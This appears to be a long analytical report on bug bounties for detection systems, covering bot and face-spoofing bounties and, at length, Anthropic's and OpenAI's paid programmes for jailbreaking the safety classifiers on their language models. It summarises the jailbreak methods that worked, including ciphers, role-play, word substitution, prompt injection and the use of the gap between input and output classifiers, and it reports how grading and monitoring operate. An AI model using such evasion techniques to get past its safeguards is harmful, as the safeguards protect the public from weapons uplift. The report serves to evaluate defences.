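DataDome, a French company, sells a service that blocks automated visitors to websites. It says the service uses thousands of machine-learning models to analyse signals from the visitor's browser and behaviour. DataDome opened its "bot bounty" to the public in February 2024, after running it privately since 2018 (DataDome, 2024). Entrants try to scrape (copy automatically) pages from test sites that the service protects. The private programme had drawn more than 80,000 attempts a month.

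The terms that DataDome published in September 2026 measure success by volume. A researcher has to scrape 30,000 pages from a single internet address, and the reward depends on the time taken:

| Time for 30,000 pages | Reward |
|---|---|
| Under an hour | €200 |
| 30 minutes | €500 |
| 10 minutes | €700 |
| Under a minute | €1,000 |

Each page contains a hidden code, which the researcher must submit to prove they read the real content. DataDome then checks its own traffic records for that address. This makes triage unusually objective, since neither side has to argue about severity. Two reports count as duplicates if they rely on the same mechanism, even if their source code differs, and a method that works on several of the test sites earns only one reward.

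Because the rules are this precise, the bounty tests only a narrow kind of attack. Even the slowest qualifying run copies more than eight pages a second from one address. DataDome says that attackers use proxy networks, which spread requests over many addresses, but the bounty excludes any method that does so. A scraper with a thousand addresses, each fetching a few pages a minute, might do a customer more harm but would earn no bounty. The terms do not specify whether the test sites use the same settings as customers' sites. If the test sites have no ordinary visitors, the company could make detection stricter there without annoying anyone.

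In June 2025 DataDome said its bounty programme had seen "zero successful hacking attempts", but acknowledged in the same article that an isolated request might get through. Both statements can be true only if success means scraping at scale. By September 2026 the programme had received 116 reports, but its page left the average and maximum rewards blank, so outsiders cannot tell whether any report has earned money. The top reward offered for defeating the detection that customers buy has fallen from €5,000 in 2024 to €1,000, while a separate DataDome programme pays up to €3,000 for ordinary software flaws.

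### Face checks

The American company FaceTec makes liveness detection, which determines whether a camera is facing a living person or a photo, mask or recording. Banks and other businesses use such checks when customers prove their identity by phone. FaceTec has offered a public "spoof bounty" since October 2019 and has published more about its results than the other vendors here. The reward applies to each of three platforms: web browsers, Android and iOS. Biometric Update's *FaceTec triples scope and payout in Spoof Bounty* reports about 10,000 participants by early 2023. The counts below come from FaceTec's *Liveness Detection Security Report* (2023).

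| Level | Method | Attacks | Bounties paid | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Photos, videos and flat masks | Over 88,000 | 2 | $30,000 |
| 2 | 3D masks costing under $300 | Over 2,000 | 0 | $30,000 |
| 3 | Film-quality masks, wax figures | Over 1,000 | 0 | $40,000 |
| 4 | Tampering with encrypted face data | About 5,000 (estimate) | 0 | $60,000 |
| 5 | Feeding in video in place of the camera | Over 14,000 | 0 | $40,000 |

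Both successful attacks came in mid-2020 and used high-quality video with a slight blur. FaceTec's chief executive, Kevin Alan Tussy, told FindBiometrics that the company responded by adjusting its decision thresholds. He said the system still rejected few genuine users, but he gave no figure.

Two successes in more than 110,000 attacks is an impressive record, but about 80% of the attacks were at the easiest level, and the total counts an attack with a printed photo the same as one with a film-quality mask. Level 4 requires the attacker to break encryption rather than fool the model, so it does not test evasion. FaceTec also reports more than a billion checks a year with no reports of fraud from customers who use the software properly. This is weaker evidence than the bounty because customers can't report fraud they haven't noticed.

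Tussy argues for bounties because laboratory tests follow standards that take years to update. He says laboratories in 2020 did not test against deepfakes that anyone could make from a single photo in five minutes, or against attacks that bypass the camera. FaceTec has a commercial interest in this argument, since it had already passed the laboratory tests and wanted to stand out from competitors that had passed them too. Still, he is right that a standing bounty can pick up a new attack method sooner than a standards committee can. In August 2026 FaceTec still advertised a $600,000 bounty, run on its production system.

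### What 264 AI vendors accept

These programmes are too few and too different to show what is normal. Piao and colleagues studied a larger group, but of companies that build AI products rather than security vendors specifically. They took their list from nine product categories compiled by the research firm Gartner, then searched bounty platforms, search engines and the standard files where websites publish security contacts for each company's policy. They found no channel for reports at 96 of the 264 companies (36%), and policies that mention AI risks at 48 (18%). Two of the researchers separately classified a sample of 100 passages from those policies and largely agreed.

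The study then counted how often policies placed each type of AI flaw in or out of scope:

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% (9 of 9) |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 | 80% (4 of 5) |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% (10 of 14) |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% (3 of 11) |

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model misjudge it, so the second row is the closest to evasion. Its 80% rests on only five mentions, so one more company accepting or refusing these reports would move the share by several points. At most four of the 264 companies in the sample expressly invite such reports. The figure for jailbreaks is somewhat more reliable, and it matches the exclusions in Google's criteria.

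Companies that don't mention AI flaws in their policies may still accept reports of them. Of the 264 companies, 115 had a channel for reports but no stated policy on AI flaws, and only seven expressly refused all reports of AI flaws. Piao and colleagues point out that Cursor, which makes a coding agent, has fixed a prompt-injection flaw even though its policy does not mention AI. They could not examine the ten private bounties in their sample, which may accept more.

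Of the companies that exclude some AI flaws, eight said that such reports show no measurable effect on security, and seven said that the behaviour is to be expected of a language model. Five said that the results cannot be reproduced, four considered the risk low, and two said that they could not patch the flaw. Google added that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. Most of these reasons apply better to an offensive chatbot reply than to an attack that evades a detector. When a phishing page gets past a filter, the victim is someone other than its author, and a tester can repeat the attempt and count the successes.

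### Should a missed detection earn money?

Vendors that refuse to pay for evasions have a strong practical case, because people can find them with little effort and keep producing more. In the 2020 malware contest, the winning team needed fewer than five queries for each success. At $250 each, HackerOne's suggested minimum for a low-severity report, that team's 50 altered files would cost a vendor $12,500 for what was largely one technique. By comparison, Sophos paid $59,400 for all its bounty reports in 2025.

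Checking reports would also take more work. Sophos has paid for 1,343 of the 7,091 submissions it has received since December 2017, and says that AI-written reports have made sorting them much harder. Its engineers spent part of one weekend trying to reproduce a flaw from a vivid report that turned out to be invented. Reporters may also act in bad faith. Sophos once paid $20,000 for a firewall flaw that attackers had begun exploiting before the report arrived, although it could not prove that the reporter was connected to them. A bounty on missed malware might encourage more abuse of this kind, since a criminal could use a new sample and then sell it to the vendor.

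Vendors can also argue that one missed scan is not a failure of the whole product. When another archive bypass entered the public catalogue as *CVE-2020-9363* (2020), Sophos objected that its endpoint products would catch the virus as soon as the user unpacked the archive. That is a fair defence of endpoint software, but the entry also lists Sophos's web gateway as affected, and a gateway has only the archive to scan.

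But customers pay for detection. A company that rewards reports of flaws in its login page but not failures to recognise malware has a bounty record that omits the product's main job. Outside bodies sometimes treat a bypass as serious. *CVE-2020-10180* (2020), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives an archive bypass of ESET's scanner a severity of 9.8 out of 10. That score probably exaggerates the danger wherever a second layer of protection would catch the file, but it is hard to reconcile with a policy that excludes local engine bypasses entirely.

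Cost is a persuasive objection to paying for each missed file, but a much weaker one to paying for a method that hides many files, which is what Bitdefender's employee wanted to reward. DataDome keeps its costs down by paying once per mechanism, and only if the mechanism works at volume. Elastic does so by paying only for techniques that trigger none of the rules in scope. An anti-malware vendor could do much the same by supplying a fixed set of samples and paying only for a technique that gets most of them past the product in working order. Checking submissions need not take much of an engineer's time either. Sophos suggests automatically replaying each submitted attack on a clean copy of the product, and the result for an evasion is easy to read because it depends only on whether the malware ran and whether the product raised an alert.

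### Legal protection and secrecy

Researchers who test detectors handle live malware and often reverse-engineer the product, so a legal safe harbour matters to them even when no bounty is offered. Kaspersky's is fairly broad. It treats research under its policy as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, waives claims under the US law against circumventing technical protections, and sets aside conflicting terms of use. It is unclear whether this covers someone who studies malware the product misses, because the product is in scope but that kind of finding is excluded. ESET promises not to sue or start a criminal investigation over "the content of the report", but does not mention the testing itself.

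Some programmes also require secrecy. SentinelOne forbids participants to discuss any vulnerability outside the programme without written consent, even after it has been fixed. CrowdStrike treats reports as its own confidential information until it approves disclosure in writing, and Anthropic's bounties on its classifiers also have confidentiality terms. In 2022 the security firm modzero found that an administrator could bypass the protection against uninstalling CrowdStrike's software. modzero considered the risk very limited. It refused to report the flaw through CrowdStrike's bounty because that meant accepting the platform's disclosure terms.

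Secrecy is hardest to justify when the vendor has also decided that a finding is not a vulnerability. Zoller, for example, says the platform's terms barred him from publishing the bypasses or getting credit for them even after Bitdefender had withdrawn the CVE numbers. He sent his next report outside the platform, under his own terms, and published it.

### Sending one report to many companies

Reporting the same flaw to several vendors separately can achieve little. Piao and colleagues cite a team that found that a single invisible change to a text could mislead commercial language-processing systems. The team reported the flaw to the companies but got little response, and most did not fix it at the time. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on someone else's model either pass reports on to its developer or tell researchers which model they use.

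Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to let researchers send one report to several recipients. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the CERT Coordination Center. Researchers wanted short forms, while the people who receive reports wanted enough detail to act on. FLARE-AI therefore starts with a few classifying questions, then shows only the further fields that apply. Six fields are required. It accepts any kind of AI flaw and allows anonymous reports, which only three of the 12 existing systems did. Researchers can download the report or have FLARE-AI send it to developers, coordinating bodies and public incident databases.

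For evasions, this could save repeated work. It could also leave a record outside the vendor's control if the researcher sends a copy to a public database. But each recipient applies its own rules about what to repair and what to pay for. For example, a report of missed malware sent to SentinelOne this way would still be out of scope.

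## Bounties on the classifiers that guard language models

Most antivirus companies will not pay for a missed detection, but Anthropic and OpenAI offer tens of thousands of dollars to people who get past the safety classifiers on their language models. These classifiers block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and both companies pay mainly for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic has published enough for outsiders to see how its results changed as it altered the system and the rules. OpenAI's announcements give the rules of each round but no results.

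### How Constitutional Classifiers work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's system of the same name. Developers start from a "constitution", a written list of content to allow and content to block. The chemical-weapons version, for example, allows explanations of school chemistry and blocks advice on purifying restricted chemicals. Listing the permitted content helps keep the classifiers from blocking everything that mentions a chemical.

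The developers then generate training examples from the list. They prompt a language model that has not been trained to refuse requests, and it writes questions and answers in each category. They translate and paraphrase these examples, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and invent new attacks. They also add harmless queries from contractors. If a new danger appears, they can write a rule for it and generate examples without waiting for real attacks.

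The system uses two classifiers, both language models retrained for the purpose. The input classifier reads the user's whole prompt and looks for harmful requests. It also looks for attempts to set up a code with the model, because the output classifier receives only the answer and might not be able to decode it. After each token the model writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

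In training, each label applies to a whole answer, but the classifier has to make predictions partway through. Training begins by comparing the score after each token, sₜ, with that label. It then gradually replaces sₜ with the highest score so far, max(s₁, …, sₜ), because in use a single high score ends the answer.

Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from their first bounty to measure how much each safeguard contributed. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with ordinary safety training. Adding the input classifier reduced the success rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The 16% rate is low, probably because participants had reworded the questions so heavily that even an unguarded model gave little harmful detail.

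The best-known result comes from a separate automated test of a later version, which guarded against chemical-weapons questions. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, though the increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions. The classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs.

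The test included attacks that the classifiers had not been trained on, but none of the attacks adapted to the system's responses. Nasr and colleagues later showed that tests without adaptive attacks can badly overstate how well a defense works. Anthropic meant its bounties to attract people who would adapt their attacks.

### Grading a universal jailbreak

Sharma and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal only if it reliably gets highly detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a domain. They focus on universal jailbreaks because a person without scientific training would need correct help at many steps of making a weapon and could not tell good answers from bad ones.

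In Sharma and colleagues' model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and a 40% chance of getting a partial one. The model treats the steps as independent and equally difficult, which they acknowledge is a simplification. If partial answers were useless, an attacker who needed answers to ten steps would have about a 0.6% chance of success (0.6¹⁰). An attacker who already knew nine of the steps would need only one answer. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic accepts that its protection is weaker against threats that require only a little guidance, and its bounties do not measure that risk.

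An answer that gets past the classifiers may contain nothing useful, so a bounty also has to check the content. Anthropic uses a rubric for each forbidden question. To create it, a model without safeguards answers the question several times, and another model lists the details that recur. If the question were how to bake sourdough, the list might include the oven temperature and the proving time. A grading model then counts how many of these details appear in a participant's answer and compares the total with the unguarded model's average. In the first bounty, an answer passed if its total was at least half that average.

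This check can overstate or understate what a technique achieves. Some participants scored well by getting very long answers that mentioned many of the listed details, or by rewording a question so that it was about something harmless. Sharma and colleagues judged many of these answers much less useful than their scores suggested. But participants had no reason to improve an answer once it reached half marks, so some techniques might have produced better answers.

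Attacks that get past the classifiers can also make the model less capable. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied two attacks that had worked on the first-generation system to difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Similarly, disguising the emails in LLMail-Inject had made many of them less effective. But the two attacks on Claude reduced its accuracy by quite different amounts, so an attacker could probably look for one that reduced it even less.

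### The first bounty

Anthropic announced the bounty in 2024 in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a system it had not yet released. About 800 people applied through HackerOne. Claude 3 Opus scored their applications for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic invited 405 people. Sharma and colleagues counted 183 as active, meaning they had sent at least 15 queries and been blocked by the classifiers at least three times.

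Participants had two months to find one technique that would get answers to ten forbidden questions about weapons. They knew how the system was built. For most of the programme, they could submit a report, learn which of their answers had passed, and try once more.

Anthropic received 113 reports and set aside 28, mostly as invalid or off-topic. None of the other 85 answered all ten questions, even when half marks counted as an answer, although nine answered more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five questions and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. Four reports answered the hardest question, and more than 30 answered the easiest. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total for partial successes.

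The often-quoted figure of more than 3,000 hours is the low end of an estimate. Sharma and colleagues estimated the time from usage logs, calibrated against the hours that 69 participants reported. Their central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a range of 3,242 to 7,417, and they warn that participants may have overstated their hours.

The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Hardly any of that traffic can have concerned weapons, so nearly all of these refusals must have been false positives. The prototype still did better than the neural networks in the 2019 malware contest, which failed completely at similarly strict settings. But it refused too many requests to be sold as a product. The bounty showed that a classifier could withstand two months of paid attacks if its owner was willing to refuse almost half of all requests.

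Sharma and colleagues also tested an improved version of the prototype, with the same rules, on a sample of the bounty's prompts. It blocked more of them than the prototype had and refused only about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. This is encouraging, but participants had designed those prompts to beat the prototype, and a person attacking the improved version directly would have tried other things.

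One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The classifiers had flagged the harmful content, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens reach the user. Anthropic attributed this to the deployment rather than the classifier and excluded it from the result. But an attacker can exploit either kind of failure, and Anthropic later stated that it treats jailbreaks caused by deployment failures as legitimate vulnerabilities.

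### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic then opened a demonstration version to the public from February 3 to 10, 2025. Participants faced eight questions about chemical weapons, arranged as levels. Two days in, the company offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

For five days nobody passed every level, but four teams did on the last two days. One team, Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had a universal jailbreak. Another winner's jailbreak was borderline universal, because it needed substantial changes for some questions and parts of the answer in the prompt for the last one. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the remaining two teams used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic paid the four teams $55,000, more than it had promised.

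According to Anthropic, the most successful methods were codes and ciphers, role-play, harmless substitutes for dangerous words, and prompt injection. Substitution and coding exploit the division of labour between the two classifiers. If the prompt establishes what a harmless-looking word stands for, a classifier that reads only the answer cannot detect the word's intended meaning.

The two tests differed in almost every respect:

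| | First bounty, 2024 | Public challenge, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 405 invited | Open |
| Participants counted | 183 | 339 |
| Duration | Two months | One week |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Questions | 10, on several kinds of weapon | 8, on chemical weapons |
| Pass mark, as a share of the unguarded score | 50% | 42% to 91%, depending on the question |
| Feedback | One retry per report | Repeated automatic grading |
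| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1, and 1 borderline |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

The second test produced a universal jailbreak even though participants spent fewer hours on it, so total effort cannot explain the result. Its pass mark was no more lenient, since participants needed more than half of the unguarded model's score on seven of the eight questions. But it had two fewer questions than the first test, and all eight were in one field, which made it easier for a single technique to cover them.

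The version tested probably mattered more, because Anthropic had sharply reduced false positives since the prototype, and a classifier that refuses less is easier to get past. The company did not publish a refusal rate for the demonstration, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Feedback also helped the attackers. Participants could send an answer to the automatic grader, adjust their technique and try again, whereas participants in the first bounty could check a report only twice. Anthropic reports that the sixth question took at least 40 rounds. Even participants who had passed seven levels needed three or more hours of active effort for the eighth. A real attacker would have no grader and would have to follow the model's instructions to find out whether they worked.

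Open entry brought in far more people, with 13,960 users trying the demonstration. The 339 are those who passed at least one level. Winners spent an estimated 50 hours each on average, with a minimum of 33. The 183 active participants in the first bounty averaged about 26 hours each, so a typical participant spent less time than even the quickest winner of the challenge. An open contest can attract a few people willing to work that hard without a panel having to guess who they are from written applications.

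Anthropic changed all of this at once, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. In both tests, the company gave participants more generous access than an attacker would have. It did not update the classifiers during the challenge, and it says that in normal use it could investigate accounts that repeatedly trigger them.

The winners' answers still contained less detail than the unguarded model's on most questions. On the first question, passing answers scored 4.2 on average, compared with 6.8 for the unguarded model. On the second, passing answers averaged 4.8 and the unguarded model scored 4.4, so by this measure the jailbreaks did not reduce detail. Participants moved on as soon as they passed, which makes the gap on the other questions hard to interpret.

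The automatic grader made some mistakes too. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those on the fourth question, apparently because it was a model trained to avoid harmful material. Anthropic estimates that regrading would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of submissions, and it regraded the work of the two people who had stalled at the last level.

### From a contest to a continuing programme

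Anthropic's next bounty, again by invitation, ran briefly in May 2025. It offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025). On May 22, the company released Claude Opus 4 with these protections and moved participants to a new programme on that model. The new programme has continued in various forms since.

Cunningham and colleagues report that participants in this later testing sent 695,000 queries to a first-generation system and found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning techniques that drew answers worth at least half marks on more than five of eight questions. Four of the 13 drew answers to all eight, and their finders reported spending 27 hours on average. Anthropic had set this system to a level that customers could tolerate, and it refused only 0.073% of ordinary traffic. The same basic design had withstood every attempt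 in the first bounty, when it refused 44% of requests, but at least four techniques defeated it at the lower setting. The questions, the guarded model and the rewards had also changed, but the much lower refusal rate is the most obvious explanation for the different results.

Anthropic adjusted the payments as it learned what participants responded to. In its May 2025 report, it gave a range of $1,500 to $26,000 and calculated that a skilled person who needed 50 hours to get the best result would earn $520 an hour. For later campaigns, it raised the maximum to $35,000 and cut the reward for techniques that answered only some of the questions. It also added 5% for each answer with at least 75% of the unguarded model's detail, because participants had been stopping at half marks.

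Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones to practise on, along with their rubrics. Cunningham and colleagues found that this improved the quality of reports. Participants now had a clearer idea of what Anthropic wanted than any outside attacker would have.

Anthropic also changed how it gave participants free access to the model. It had given them credits for its ordinary service, and some may have used these for other work, so Cunningham and colleagues count only queries from people whose requests the classifiers blocked more than 5% of the time. Anthropic has since provided a version of the model that is only for testing and uses no credits.

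Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* sets out the current terms. People can apply at any time, and accepted participants can submit reports at any time. They test the classifiers that protect Anthropic's most advanced model, using harmful biology questions shared only with them. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. It grades the answers with an internal rubric, at its sole discretion.

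The programme's second purpose is to test how Anthropic monitors past conversations. The company runs slower, more powerful classifiers over them to look for jailbreaks that the live classifiers missed. Because it knows which accounts belong to bounty participants, it can check whether the slower classifiers flag those accounts. Anthropic also watches black markets for jailbreaks, and says it would consider raising its rewards if it found universal jailbreaks selling for more elsewhere.

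People without an invitation can use the form in Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* to report a universal jailbreak that elicits information on biological threats. The form mentions no reward.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI began its own series in July 2025. Its defences also include detectors. Cunningham and colleagues describe a fast classifier that checks whether a conversation concerns a dangerous topic such as biology, with a more expensive one behind it for the conversations that do. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) covered ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks, and three further rounds have followed:

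| Round | Target | Challenge | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 questions | $25,000 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 questions | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in the Codex desktop app | 5 questions | $25,000 |
| July 2026 onward | GPT-5.6 and later models | A fixed biosafety challenge | $50,000 |

OpenAI has required an application and a confidentiality agreement in every round. It looks for experience in security, biology or testing AI systems, and in 2025 it also asked for a 150-word plan. The latest round, which OpenAI (2026) announced on July 9, made the programme continuous. GPT-5.5 stayed in scope until July 27, also at the higher reward.

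OpenAI defines success more narrowly than Anthropic does. In OpenAI's first three rounds, a participant had to find one prompt that would get answers to every question from a clean chat. Anthropic pays for a technique, which may take several turns and some adaptation to each question.

From September 2025, a prompt that got every answer qualified only if it did not trigger moderation. This makes the bounty a better test of the detectors, because participants must evade them. But evading both the detectors and the model's own refusals is harder, so a round without a winner would reveal less about whether attackers could get answers before OpenAI acted against their accounts.

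In both 2025 rounds, OpenAI offered $10,000 to the first team that got all ten questions answered using several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) was the last announcement to list that prize, and in 2026 OpenAI offered only unspecified smaller awards for partial wins. The dropped prize was for a more realistic attack than the main one, because a person seeking help with a weapon would have no reason to use only one prompt.

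OpenAI's announcements do not specify how much detail an answer needs, how many people took part in earlier rounds or whether anyone won. OpenAI may have raised the reward to $50,000 because too few people were trying, because the task had become harder, or because it wanted to pay more than Anthropic. It offers even more for some ordinary software flaws. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, reports a maximum of nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws.

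### Secrecy and outside checking

Both companies require participants to keep their findings secret. Anthropic lets participants reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need its permission to disclose the questions, details of the classifiers, the identities of other participants or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed.

There are good reasons for much of this secrecy. A working universal jailbreak is dangerous to publish because anyone who can copy text can use it, which is not true of most software flaws. A list of the questions would show which steps experts consider most important in making a weapon. Old jailbreaks can also remain useful after the flaw is fixed, because an attacker can vary them or try them on another company's model.

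Anthropic treats conventional flaws differently. In the May 2026 policy for its ordinary security bounty, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish once the timing is agreed, and promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. That policy excludes jailbreaks. Under the safety programme's terms, a participant who discovered that a technique also worked on a competitor's model would apparently need Anthropic's consent to warn the competitor, and the resulting delay seems unlikely to make anyone safer.

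Secrecy also leaves participants without an independent check on how the company grades their work. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises both companies for strict entry requirements and confidentiality agreements, and calls for published examples of accepted and rejected reports. When the post appeared, OpenAI's separate programme for flaws in its agents had rewarded six reports, and recent rewards averaged $250. The post considers robust systems the most likely explanation for these figures, but does not rule out that few people had heard of the programme or that OpenAI was interpreting its rules to avoid paying.

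If Anthropic had announced only that 183 people in the first bounty failed to find a universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours, readers would have given the classifiers far too much credit. The 44% refusal rate changes the meaning of that result, and publishing it did not help attackers. The pass mark and the numbers of participants, queries and successful reports also help readers interpret a result without helping attackers. Anthropic has released most of these figures for several systems, while OpenAI's announcements contain none of them for completed rounds.

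A sensible compromise would be to keep the prompts and questions private but publish the totals for every round, including the false positive rate. Anthropic's public challenge went further by naming the winners and describing their methods in general terms, so even a test involving chemical weapons does not require complete confidentiality.

Outside testers can also check these systems without joining a bounty. Anthropic has given government institutes in Britain and the United States access to versions of its classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues mention that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks in a newer system after bounty participants had found none, though the experts needed considerable effort and automated tools.

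Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested versions of the model with the biological classifiers on and off. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that, without the classifiers, rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening of dangerous biological orders. OpenAI then supplied an updated version, which refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had always refused them, so a bounty participant testing the complete product would probably not have noticed that one layer of protection was missing.

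## The Fable 5 case of June 2026

Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. By then, participants in a public bug bounty had made about 100,000 attempts to get past a close copy of its cybersecurity safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak. On June 12, the US government restricted access to the model because researchers at Amazon had found a bypass. The two results are compatible because the bounty counted only completed attack tasks, such as building ransomware. Amazon's researchers had got the model to find flaws in software, a less dangerous task that many other models could also do.

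### The model and its safeguards

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone but gave Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations that defend important software. Anthropic's system card shows why the company wanted strong safeguards on the public version. In a test based on known Firefox crashes, Mythos 5 wrote a full working exploit in 88.4% of 250 trials, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, previously the company's most capable model on general release.

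Fable 5's cyber safeguards work in two stages. First, a probe screens all traffic by monitoring the model's internal activity. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model trained as a classifier, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks the conversation. If it does, on most interfaces Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable 5 and the user sees a notice. Anthropic trained the classifier on harmful exchanges, versions of them rewritten to resemble jailbreaks, and attacks from its own automated testers.

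On a benchmark of browser exploits, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns, so Fable 5 could do a fair amount of work before they blocked it.

Anthropic also chose to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". The owner of the mail filter would do the same by lowering the threshold. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that the safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure includes correct blocks as well as mistaken ones, and also covers the classifiers for biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities, so it is not a false positive rate.

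### Two bounties with different targets

Gray Swan hosted a public and a private bounty on the cyber safeguards. Participants in both worked inside a version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They could write the system prompt, add tools and use other models, as long as the tested model did all the key intellectual work.

The tasks included exploiting vulnerabilities, writing ransomware and worms, and breaking into a target system. Anthropic chose tasks that its older models Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards rather than a lack of ability. It counted universal jailbreaks separately from task-specific ones, which work on only one task.

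By June 5 the public bounty had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believes took on the order of 1,000 hours. It produced two task-specific jailbreaks and no universal one. Both worked on simpler tasks with some legitimate uses, and both needed rewording or extra software tailored to the task. The private bounty received 2,000 submissions and produced no jailbreaks.

Only participants in the private bounty attacked Fable 5. Participants in the public one attacked Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had given the same classifier and a probe trained on the same data. A probe depends on the internal workings of its model, so the two models' safeguards were similar but not identical. The launch announcement's main text cites "over 1,000 hours" of testing in its discussion of Fable 5's classifiers, so a reader could easily assume that participants had spent those hours on Fable 5.

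A thousand hours is also far less than people spent on Anthropic's first classifier bounty or on its public challenge in 2025. If the figures for attempts and hours are about right, participants made one attempt every 36 seconds on average. At that pace, few attempts can have been serious efforts at a long attack, and many were probably quick tries that the safeguards stopped early.

Anthropic also acknowledges that participants could not run highly automated attacks, because they had no programmatic access to the model, and that they could not rewind a conversation after a block. It says identity checks and a short run reduced the number of attempts on Fable 5 itself.

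Anthropic gave the attacker more freedom in an internal test. The attacker was a version of Opus 4.7 trained not to refuse requests, which could send up to 400 turns and rewind whenever it was blocked. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 under their ordinary safeguards. Anthropic does not consider the 5% a significant weakness because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses. But people in the private bounty had got nothing from Fable 5, which suggests that the ability to rewind, or software's ability to keep trying, made a difference.

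Anthropic turned the private bounty into paid work by the hour, because the task was so hard that participants might otherwise have lost interest.

### Expert testers got further

Anthropic also gave its tasks or its safeguards to several outside organisations before release:

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5, launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | A single-turn jailbreak, later extended to some multi-step attacks |
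| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier method, and about five more on another | One Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | Probably Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No working ransomware |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | No task completed, but uneven blocking of borderline requests |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5, launch safeguards | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No harmful single-turn request answered |

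Trajectory Labs had developed its Firefox method on an earlier version of the safeguards, and it spent the five days making the method work against the launch version. It found no universal jailbreak.

The UK institute and the unnamed partner tested the same version of the safeguards and got opposite results on single-turn requests. The partner used jailbreaks that were already public, which Anthropic's developers could have trained against. The institute's testers developed their own and within hours got answers about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Nasr and colleagues had found the same difference between fixed and adaptive attacks in the defences they tested.

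With about two more days, the institute's testers could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several steps of a malicious task using its tools. They could not reliably get it through a complete long task, and they were still working on this when Anthropic released the model. They called the results interim. They had to adapt their methods to long agentic tasks in a short testing window, and they warned that the time they took does not measure the safeguards' relative robustness and cannot be compared with their tests of other models.

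Anthropic expected the classifiers to hold up for several days of continuous attack by top experts. Judged by the institute's result, they did not do so for single answers, but they lasted at least until release for complete attacks.

The experts' results differ from the bounty's partly because the two defined success differently. Bounty participants had to get more than a single forbidden answer to complete a task, so the institute's first jailbreak would not have counted in either bounty.

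### A public claim and an export ban

After the release, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by "Pliny the Liberator" claimed to have got past Fable 5's safeguards and shared examples. According to Kovacs in SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The company added that its main safeguards are separate from the model, so overcoming the model's own refusals does not switch them off. A wider review of recent use found no evidence that anyone had obtained dangerous material.

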